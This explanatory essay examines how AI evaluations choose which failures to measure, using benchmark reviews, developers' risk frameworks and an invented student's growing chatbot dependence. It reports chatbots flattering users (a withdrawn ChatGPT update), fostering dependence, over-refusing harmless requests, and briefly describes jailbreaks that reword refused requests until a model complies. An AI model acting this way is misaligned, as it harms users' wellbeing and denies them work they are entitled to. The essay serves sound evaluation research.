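# How AI evaluations choose which failures count, and why harms such as dependence and manipulation go unmeasured

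## What do the standard tests of an AI model measure?

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of how an AI system behaves or affects its users. Developers run evaluations to compare versions of a model and decide whether to release one, and regulators rely on them to judge whether a system is safe enough. No evaluation counts everything that could go wrong, so someone has to choose which failures lower the score. That choice matters because developers train and select models partly by these scores. Rude language and wrong answers are fairly easy to count, but users' dependence on chatbots and chatbots' manipulation of users are much harder to test for.

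### Benchmarks, metrics and what they stand for

A common form of evaluation is the benchmark, a standardised set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. The score is called the metric. The quality the benchmark is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability or safety, is called the construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evaluators use a proxy, which is something they can count instead.

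*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is its construct. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the answer key. A score of 95% shows that a model can solve word problems of this sort, but does not by itself show that the model can reason. Construct validity is the extent to which the metric supports that further claim.

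Researchers often don't defend the claim that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots) from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for that claim. About a fifth did not define what they were trying to measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, and "harmlessness" is one of the reviewers' examples. Safety scores are therefore harder to defend than arithmetic scores, because people who disagree about what is harmless will still agree on the answer to a word problem.

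Evaluators also separate what a model can do from what it does in ordinary use. Capability evaluations test the upper limit of an ability, such as solving equations or breaking into computers. Safety evaluations test how the model behaves when a conversation could lead to harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. OpenAI set the model's reasoning effort to the maximum for the capability tests. It used the lowest setting for the safety tests because the vast majority of people use the model at that setting.

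A high capability score can also mean that a model is more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack well-defended systems, without a human directing it. This put the model over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the company strengthened its safeguards before releasing it.

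### Four common measures

To measure toxicity, an evaluator collects a model's replies to a set of prompts and runs each reply through a classifier, a separate program that scores text. For years the usual classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores each text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The evaluator picks a cut-off, such as 0.7, and reports the share of replies that score above it. If 12 out of 1,000 replies do, the toxicity rate is 1.2%.

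That 1.2% is less reliable than it looks. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the classifier scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It processes only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw scaled the scores against an artificial collection of texts, half of them toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

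Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its likely successors work in much the same way. Some, such as Llama Guard, let the evaluator define harm in an instruction. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement in one respect, although it means that whoever writes the instruction chooses the definition.

Factual accuracy is easiest to score when each question has one right answer. The evaluator compares the model's answers with a key and counts the matches. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used it alone.

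Ordinary conversation has no answer key, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the judge web access, had it look for factual errors, and reported both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one. The two rates can differ widely. If ten responses make twenty claims each, and four of the 200 claims are false, two in one response and two in another, the error rate is 2% by claims and 20% by responses. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult prompts, some of them from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, so neither rate estimates how often an ordinary user encounters a false statement.

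Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The evaluator sends the model harmful requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime, and has a person or an LLM judge whether each reply is a refusal. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so developers also test for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, typically because they touch on a sensitive subject.

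A model that does well on one of these rates may not do well on the other. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had both a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

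OpenAI has since come to rely less on refusals as a measure of safety. Its main metric for GPT-6 Astra, the safe completion rate, is based on whether the model's response and actions break OpenAI's safety policies. A model can pass without refusing any request, but OpenAI still counts as failures only what its policies forbid. On a similar metric in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged from 0.765 for gore to 0.997 for nonviolent crime, on prompts that OpenAI built around cases its existing models were handling badly.

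Data on user satisfaction come from people using the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, lists the usual sources: thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The votes give an approval rate, but only for replies that users rated. The comparisons give a win rate, the share of cases in which users preferred the new model's answer to the old one's. Usage patterns can include return rates, such as the share of users who come back within a week. Return rates don't distinguish users who come back because the chatbot is useful from those who find it hard to stay away.

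### From scores to a released model

The same post describes how OpenAI trained and released its chat models in 2025. OpenAI started with a base model that had already learned to predict text, and first tuned it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote responses to a prompt, OpenAI scored them with reward signals, and each update made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Reward signals can represent correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour. Using a metric as a reward signal therefore changes the behaviour it measures.

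A candidate for release then went through offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed or simulated prompts before any user sees it. In-house experts also spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations, which could block the launch, dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage. Very little in this process would have flagged a problem if a person asked for nothing dangerous and liked the answers.

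### An invented case

The following student and all the numbers are invented. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar case, in which a college student uses an AI system as a companion for several months.

Jonas is in his first term at a university in a city where he knows nobody. He talks to a chatbot every evening for three months. One night in the seventh week, he writes that his flatmates have invited him to a pub quiz, but he is worn out and would rather stay in and talk. He asks whether it is normal to be this tired. The chatbot replies that many students find the first term exhausting, that adults generally need at least seven hours of sleep, and that there is nothing wrong with a quiet night. Then it asks how his seminar went.

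The reply does well on all four measures:

- **Toxicity:** the classifier returns 0.02, far below the cut-off of 0.7.
- **Accuracy:** the judge finds two factual claims, about tired students and about sleep, and no errors.
- **Refusal:** the request was harmless and the chatbot answered it, so there is no over-refusal. The rate for harmful requests does not apply.
- **Satisfaction:** Jonas gives a thumbs-up. In a side-by-side comparison he prefers this reply to one that urged him to try the quiz for an hour. He is back the next evening.

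It would be hard to fault the reply by reading it, either. Jonas really was tired, and people are entitled to skip a quiz.

Jonas rang his sister every Sunday in September, but by the end of term he has not rung her for five weeks. His flatmates have stopped inviting him to things, and he has dropped the climbing club he joined in the first week. He goes to bed at two in the morning. He has the chatbot draft every message to his tutor, and when the service went down for an evening he could not concentrate on anything else. None of this appears in the four scores, which are as good in December as they were in September, and return visits have gone up.

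Averaging over the whole term would not help. Thirty replies an evening for ninety evenings comes to 2,700 replies, and if every one passes, so does the average. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general argument that harms of this kind build up over many exchanges, each of which can look benign when an evaluator examines it alone. The student in this example is invented, so only studies of real users could show how often anything like this happens.

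The story also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the change in Jonas. Many lonely first-year students drop a club and stay up too late without using a chatbot. To attribute the change to the conversations, an evaluator would need to compare Jonas with similar students who did not have them. Another student might get much the same replies, like them just as well, and gain enough confidence from them to go to the quiz the following week. The scores for the two students would be the same, so an evaluator who had only those scores could not tell which student was which.

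The four measures are fairly typical in what they assess. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from computing papers. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between the user and the output, with some measures counted in more than one category. Of the 201 measures of interaction, 81 concerned trust. The search covered papers up to August 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to more recent work on AI companions.

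### Two ways to miss a harm

Sometimes a harm goes unrecorded because nobody chose to measure it. Nobody counted Jonas's phone calls, or asked him in September and again in December how many people he had spoken to that week, though a short questionnaire would have been enough.

In other cases, an evaluator chooses a measure that gives the same result whether or not the harm occurs. A developer who worried about lonely users and tracked their satisfaction would have found Jonas among its happiest customers. With ten times as many ratings, the developer would know more precisely how much users like the replies but would learn nothing more about what happens to those users. Manipulation is similarly hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that finding manipulative language in a response does not confirm that it influenced anyone's decision.

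A new test can cover a harm that earlier tests left out and still not measure its effect on people. OpenAI now reports a score for emotional reliance, its term for a user's unhealthy need for the chatbot's company. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies in long conversations with a simulated user, which is a language model playing the person. A simulated user has no friends or family to lose touch with, so the score covers only the model's side of the conversation.

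## Where do value judgements enter an evaluation?

Before OpenAI could report a score for emotional reliance, it had to decide that this harm was worth testing and which replies would fail the test. Both decisions require value judgements, meaning judgements about what is good, bad or important. Tests of toxicity and accuracy also require them, but people notice the judgements less because these tests are familiar.

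*Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests, argues that values enter through the choice and weighting of tasks and through the standards researchers use to judge whether a benchmark is valid. It also describes a feedback loop in which researchers fit their models, hardware and incentives to a benchmark, making it hard to change course. An evaluator's early choices also limit the later ones, so it helps to examine them in order.

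### Which harms count, and harms to whom

Evaluators don't test for harms that are not on their list. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, issued in December 2025 covered malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems (xAI, 2025). The version that took effect in June 2026 added "harmful manipulation", a term from the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (xAI, 2026). xAI defines this as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that keeps one lonely student up until two in the morning would probably fall outside that definition, since nobody is misusing it and only one person is worse off.

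The evaluator must also decide whose harm to count. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of measuring how often a model writes text that demeans social groups. There are far too many groups to test them all, so the evaluator might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A model that demeaned only religious minorities would then get a perfect score.

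### Turning a construct into something countable

An evaluator who has chosen a harm and a group of people must still decide what to count. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) takes its account of this step from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured constructs such as political ideology. It defines a measurement model as a statistical model that links the construct to observable data, and every such model rests on assumptions.

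Even measuring height requires some. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. After that, each reading is the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

If errors in measuring height average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. If the errors tend in one direction, more measurements won't correct them. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise but wrong answer. Similarly, adding prompts to a benchmark reduces random error but doesn't remove any bias in the scoring.

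Jacobs and Wallach describe a case in which a proxy did serious harm. Some American health-care programmes offer extra help to patients with complex conditions, and many of the models that select patients use the cost of their care as a proxy for how much care they need. But a very ill person who has trouble getting treatment may have low costs. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one of these models and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could underestimate how much care some patients need.

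People disagree about what some constructs mean. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested, and their main example is fairness. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

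Both sides can be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The program labels 50 people in the first group high risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. The high-risk label is correct 80% of the time in both groups. But among people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly labels 10 out of 50 in the first group (20%) and 4 out of 80 in the second (5%). When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot meet both standards of fairness, so someone has to choose between them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate this choice openly as a question of values. When experts debate it as mathematics, the people the program affects have little chance to take part.

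Dependence can also mean several things. Wallach and colleagues recommend starting with everything people mean by a word, which they call the background concept, and narrowing it to one explicit definition before building any instrument to measure it. Dependence might be defined as distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Jonas, the invented student, would meet that definition on the evening when the service went down. It might also be defined as loss of contact with other people, which would show in his calls to his sister. A woman who sees her friends every day but can no longer write a letter without the chatbot might meet neither definition.

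Wallach and colleagues want this argument to come before the technical work because users and policymakers can take part in it, whereas few of them can engage with a classifier or a scoring rule. The evaluator still has choices to make once the definition is fixed. To find demeaning text, for instance, the evaluator could ask sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or paid crowdworkers, who may disagree about which text is demeaning.

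An evaluator can check a new measure against an established one, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement may be misleading. Two scores that both count arrests as crimes will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Two benchmarks for dependence could likewise agree because they use the same LLM judge.

### Answers, conversations, people and societies

The evaluator then chooses what to score, and this choice can change the result even when the model's behaviour stays the same. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) criticises the field for relying on one-time tests that don't account for how models interact with people.

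Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations encourage dependence. The failure rate is 1% of conversations whether every user has one bad conversation or ten users have 100 each and the other 990 have none. Whether the second pattern is worse depends partly on a factual question, whether the harm builds up, and partly on a value judgement about how much a severe harm to a few people matters compared with a slight harm to many.

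An evaluator who follows each user will still miss some harms. If enough students on Jonas's corridor spend their evenings with a chatbot, the climbing club may close. Students who never used the chatbot would then lose the club too, but a survey of users would not include them.

### How much evidence is enough?

Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. In December 2025, xAI set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI gave no reason for either number.

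*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how these limits related to any model of the risks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version with the same MASK limit, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. A stricter limit would not answer that objection, because it would still use MASK as the proxy for that risk.

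In the June 2026 version, xAI gives neither number in its section on accepting risk. It bases the decision on risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This is more open about the role of judgement, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model should have passed. Rismani and colleagues found that many published measures lack guidance on setting meaningful thresholds, so developers get little help from research.

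Philosophers of science have long debated whether accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that it does. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk, a term introduced by the philosopher Carl Hempel.

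The same reasoning applies to chatbot tests. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 long conversations and finds none in which the chatbot encourages dependence. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5% (0.97^100). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.3% would take about 1,000 conversations without a failure. Statistics cannot show whether 3% is low enough, or whether a 5% chance of a false all-clear is acceptable. The answers might reasonably differ for a chatbot that recommends films and one that children use as a companion.

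Rudner placed the value judgement at the point where a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make similar judgements earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Douglas's main case is the research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant that may cause cancer. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the slides of rat liver from that study in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The number of tumours differed across the three readings. In 1990, seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths and resorted to majority voting.

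A pathologist in a dioxin study who counts every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Counting them all as cancerous may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. With a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A larger or more accurate study can reduce both, but Douglas notes that even a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

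People who label chatbot replies face similar borderline cases. A chatbot that writes "I'm always here for you" might be comforting a user or encouraging dependence. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, 20 are clear failures and 60 are borderline. The failure rate is 2% if the borderline replies pass and 8% if they fail. If the limit is 5%, whether the model passes depends on how the labellers are told to treat borderline replies.

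### Can evaluators leave the values to others?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses but report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that verdict cannot suit both.

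The doctor and the vet can agree on the probability that the batch is clean and still make different decisions about using it. Jeffrey uses the rule that a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If there is a 99.9% chance that the batch is clean, using it is worthwhile when the harm from a bad batch is less than 999 times the benefit from a good one. The vet might put the harm at 100 times the benefit and use the batch, while the doctor might put it at 10,000 times and refuse.

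Much of this is good advice for people who test AI systems. A developer can publish a model's failure rate with a margin of error instead of announcing that the model passed. A school and a software company can then each decide what failure rate is acceptable.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was one of the strongest against his view and might be fatal to it. Douglas adds a practical objection: scientists have already decided how to classify the borderline slides by the time a probability reaches the public, and people who use the probability cannot weigh risks they don't know about. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value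 judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

Whichever side is right about probabilities, Jeffrey's proposal does not cover the choice of what to measure, because it assumes that the hypothesis has already been chosen. If a developer tests only toxicity and accuracy, a school that cares most about dependence can set its own limits for those two results, but it learns nothing about dependence from them.

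Publishing the model's raw answers would partly help, because other people could check them for answers that flatter users or discourage them from seeing friends. But the answers wouldn't include Jonas's phone calls, which couldn't be recovered unless someone had recorded them at the time.

Rudner's opponents accepted that values guide the choice of problems. They argued that this choice comes before science and is not part of its method. That argument may protect an ideal of value-free science, but it does little to help someone reading a table of safety scores, because the choice of tests has already determined what the table can show.

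### What happens to a harm that nobody weights

The effect is easiest to see when an evaluator combines several results into one score. Here are the failure rates of two invented models:

| | Toxicity | Accuracy | Dependence | Average of toxicity and accuracy | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 4% | 30% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Model B | 3% | 6% | 5% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

Lower scores are better. A developer who tests only toxicity and accuracy will prefer model A, but one who also tests dependence and counts all three equally will prefer model B.

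Equal weights are only one option. Let *w* be the weight on dependence, with the rest split equally between the other two tests. The scores are then:

A = 2.5(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 2.5 + 27.5*w*

B = 4.5(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 4.5 + 0.5*w*

A's score is worse than B's when 27*w* is greater than 2, that is, when *w* is above about 7.4%. Anyone who gives dependence more weight than that should choose B. Leaving the test out has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a weight of zero, so a developer who never thought about dependence would release the same model as one who decided it did not matter.

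Equal weights are also a value judgement, because they treat a failed dependence test as exactly as bad as a failed toxicity test. An evaluator can change a test's influence without changing its weight, by making the prompts easier or harder. If easier prompts halved both models' failure rates on dependence, to 15% and 2.5%, the tipping point would rise to about 13.8%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between failures of different severity. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their severity levels.

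Yu and colleagues also suggest adjusting results for how often each kind of request occurs. This means multiplying the share of those requests that a model fails to refuse by their share of real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries in a collection of real conversations. The calculation gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in 91,000 queries and one unrefused hateful or toxic request in 15,000. By frequency alone, the second problem is about six times bigger. Someone who thinks an average failure on self-harm does more than six times as much damage as one on hate or toxicity would reverse that order, and the usage data cannot show whether they are right.

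A benchmark's name can make its omissions harder to notice. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines two benchmarks that researchers treated as tests of general ability. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of language tasks in English.

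Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that any dataset is similarly finite and tied to a context, and that the tasks in these benchmarks often look like whatever their builders had easily available. They object to calling the results general, though they do not deny that the benchmarks are useful. By the same reasoning, it would be fair to label model A's 2.5% "toxicity and accuracy failures" but not "safety score".

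### Unavoidable, arbitrary and biased choices

Making value judgements does not by itself make an evaluation biased. An evaluator who combines three results, for example, has to decide how much weight to give each.

A choice is arbitrary when nobody can give a reason for it and another choice would have served as well. xAI's limit of 1 in 2 on MASK looks arbitrary, although the company may have had unpublished reasons for it. Arbitrary choices need not favour anyone, and they may not matter much if the ranking stays the same under every plausible alternative.

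A choice is biased when the evaluator makes it to get a particular result. Douglas lets values guide choices that scientists make under uncertainty, such as how to classify a borderline slide, but not judgements about whether evidence supports a hypothesis, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. A company that worries about harm to children may ask for more test conversations before it calls a companion chatbot safe. It should not throw out conversations that went badly because a launch date is near, or try several ways of weighting finished results and publish the one under which its own model wins.

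An arbitrary weight and a biased one can look identical to outsiders, since both may appear as a number without an explanation. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results makes it harder to choose them to get a particular outcome. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made instead. For the two invented models, an evaluator could do this by publishing all six failure rates and the tipping point of 7.4%. People who disagree about how much dependence matters could all accept those figures. A company that gave dependence a weight of 5% and released model A would then have to explain why it had not chosen 10%, which would have favoured model B.

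## Which harms are tested for, and who decides?

An evaluator can publish a tipping point for dependence only if somebody has tested for it, and most safety tests cover other harms. Researchers have reviewed hundreds of benchmarks and developers' reports to find out which harms are tested for. Developers' risk policies and several new laws show who chose those harms.

### What safety benchmarks cover

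Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how much the builders already knew about the harm. For 170 (81%), the builders fixed both the harm and the prompts in advance. An evaluator might, for example, send every model the same prompts known to draw out racist text. Another 33 are designed to find new ways to trigger a known harm, for instance by having a program reword a refused request until the model complies. Five cover problems familiar elsewhere in machine learning but rare in safety testing, such as the drop in performance when real data differ from training data. Only two are designed to find behaviour nobody had predicted.

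The format of the tests limits which harms they can detect. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the evaluator scores each reply to a single message on its own, which cannot detect a harm that takes three months to develop. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is the share of replies that pass or fail.

Only 72 benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues recommend including one because readers may otherwise take a good score as proof of general safety. The statement takes only a paragraph to write, so effort can hardly explain why two-thirds of builders omit it. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

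Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks of all kinds, warn that research and policy can be misdirected when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to what it is meant to measure. They published a checklist to help builders avoid this. It can improve a test that someone has already decided to build, but it won't make anyone build a test for dependence.

Benchmarks can also mislead about the harms they do cover. Written as a formula, Yu and colleagues' adjustment for how often people make each kind of request is:

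exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. Yu and colleagues took it from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Their main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, which is why those two rows don't fit the formula. With the rates from their appendix, the results for Claude 3 Haiku are:

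| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 queries |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the model lets through nearly ten times as many sexual requests because users make many more of them. In the uncorrected table, violence looks like the more common problem. WildChat's users may not be typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures.

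The formula works only for harms that users ask for. Nobody asks a chatbot to make them dependent on it, so a case like Jonas's has no refusal rate and no prevalence, and cannot appear in the table.

Other benchmarks largely measure something different from the quality they are named after. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a "capabilities score" that summarised their results on general tests of ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Truthfulness scores, for instance, rose with capability, so a developer could train a larger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing.

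Bias scores correlated only weakly with capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth. The models in that study are now old, and the correlations may have changed. But the result shows that developers could not rely on general progress to remove every harm, and that sycophancy needed its own test.

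### What developers report

Benchmarks are available to anyone, so a developer might use a wider range of tests than the benchmark builders had in mind. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) checked what developers disclose by examining 186 reports they published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders.

The researchers checked each report for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, so a badly designed test could still earn a 3.

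Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap is probably because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies had something to report, whereas developers scored zero on any subject they didn't report on. That problem doesn't affect comparisons between developers. In a sample of providers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32.

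Developers have also stopped reporting some things they used to report. In the last three quarters of 2022, the quarterly average for reporting on environmental costs was between 1.43 and 2.25. In the first three quarters of 2025, it never rose above 0.27. Reporting on bias declined less steadily and recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for the most recent release in the study.

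The change over those three years may reflect companies' reluctance to report, since electricity did not become harder to measure. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers, and one called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that companies play down bias in the current political climate, and a third linked the attention to toxicity with companies' fear for their reputations. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The sample was small and included few people from outside Europe and North America, but the accounts fit the scores, which are highest for sensitive content and close to zero for working conditions.

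Dependence and manipulation are not among the seven subjects. The classification that Reuel and colleagues used separates properties of a model from its effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. They left out those effects because they depend on how people use a model, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know in advance. That limit is sensible for one study, but it means a developer could score 3 on every subject without having examined how its model affects a user like Jonas.

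### Why these harms and not others

Cost explains much of why developers test for some harms and not others. If an LLM judge costs one cent per reply, a developer can score 10,000 replies for $100 and have the results the same day. Following 1,000 users for three months and paying each $50 would cost $50,000 before salaries, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, says that more frequent releases call for evaluations that can keep up.

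Measuring dependence directly means tracking people's feelings and behaviour over time. Evaluators instead score what the model writes, which is much easier to collect. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that worked for years on the harms of social media, compares this to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Outside researchers have even fewer options, because companies rarely publish data on users' welfare, and companion services such as Character.AI offer no direct access to their models for testing.

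Developers also tend to focus on particular causes of harm. OpenAI plans its safeguards around severe harm caused either by a malicious user exploiting the model or by a misaligned model acting by itself. Jonas is a customer using the chatbot for the purpose it was sold for. He isn't malicious, and nothing suggests that the chatbot has escaped anyone's control. A safety team looking for attackers or a loss of control has no particular reason to consider a case like his.

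Legal exposure gives companies another reason to test some harms first. Yu and colleagues show how to turn a failure rate into an expected cost, and their example is copyright. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, failed on 0.6% of copyright requests in a test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. About 1% of WildChat queries fit a jailbreak pattern, and roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements reach court. A small service with 1,000 daily users might handle 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical award of damages is about $31,600. The product is:

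0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,600 ≈ $14,000 a year

Yu and colleagues round this to $10,000, since several of the factors are guesses. They apply the 1%, for example, to every jailbreak as if it were about copyright. But a manager can still compare that sum with the price of a test. For dependence, nobody could estimate the share of cases that reach court, and courts have no usual award for harms such as losing touch with a sister.

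### The developers' own lists

The largest developers publish policies that list the risks serious enough to delay or stop a release. These lists matter more than any single benchmark because they determine which risks get a company's most expensive testing.

OpenAI has tracked three kinds of capability since April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be added, a risk must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, tests that closely track it, and a threat of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

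OpenAI had also tracked persuasion, but removed it when it adopted the five criteria, saying that such risks did not fit them. It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one. OpenAI also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and promised to handle them in other ways, including a ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued research into users' emotional well-being. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the clearer categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. In the same month, OpenAI released and then withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

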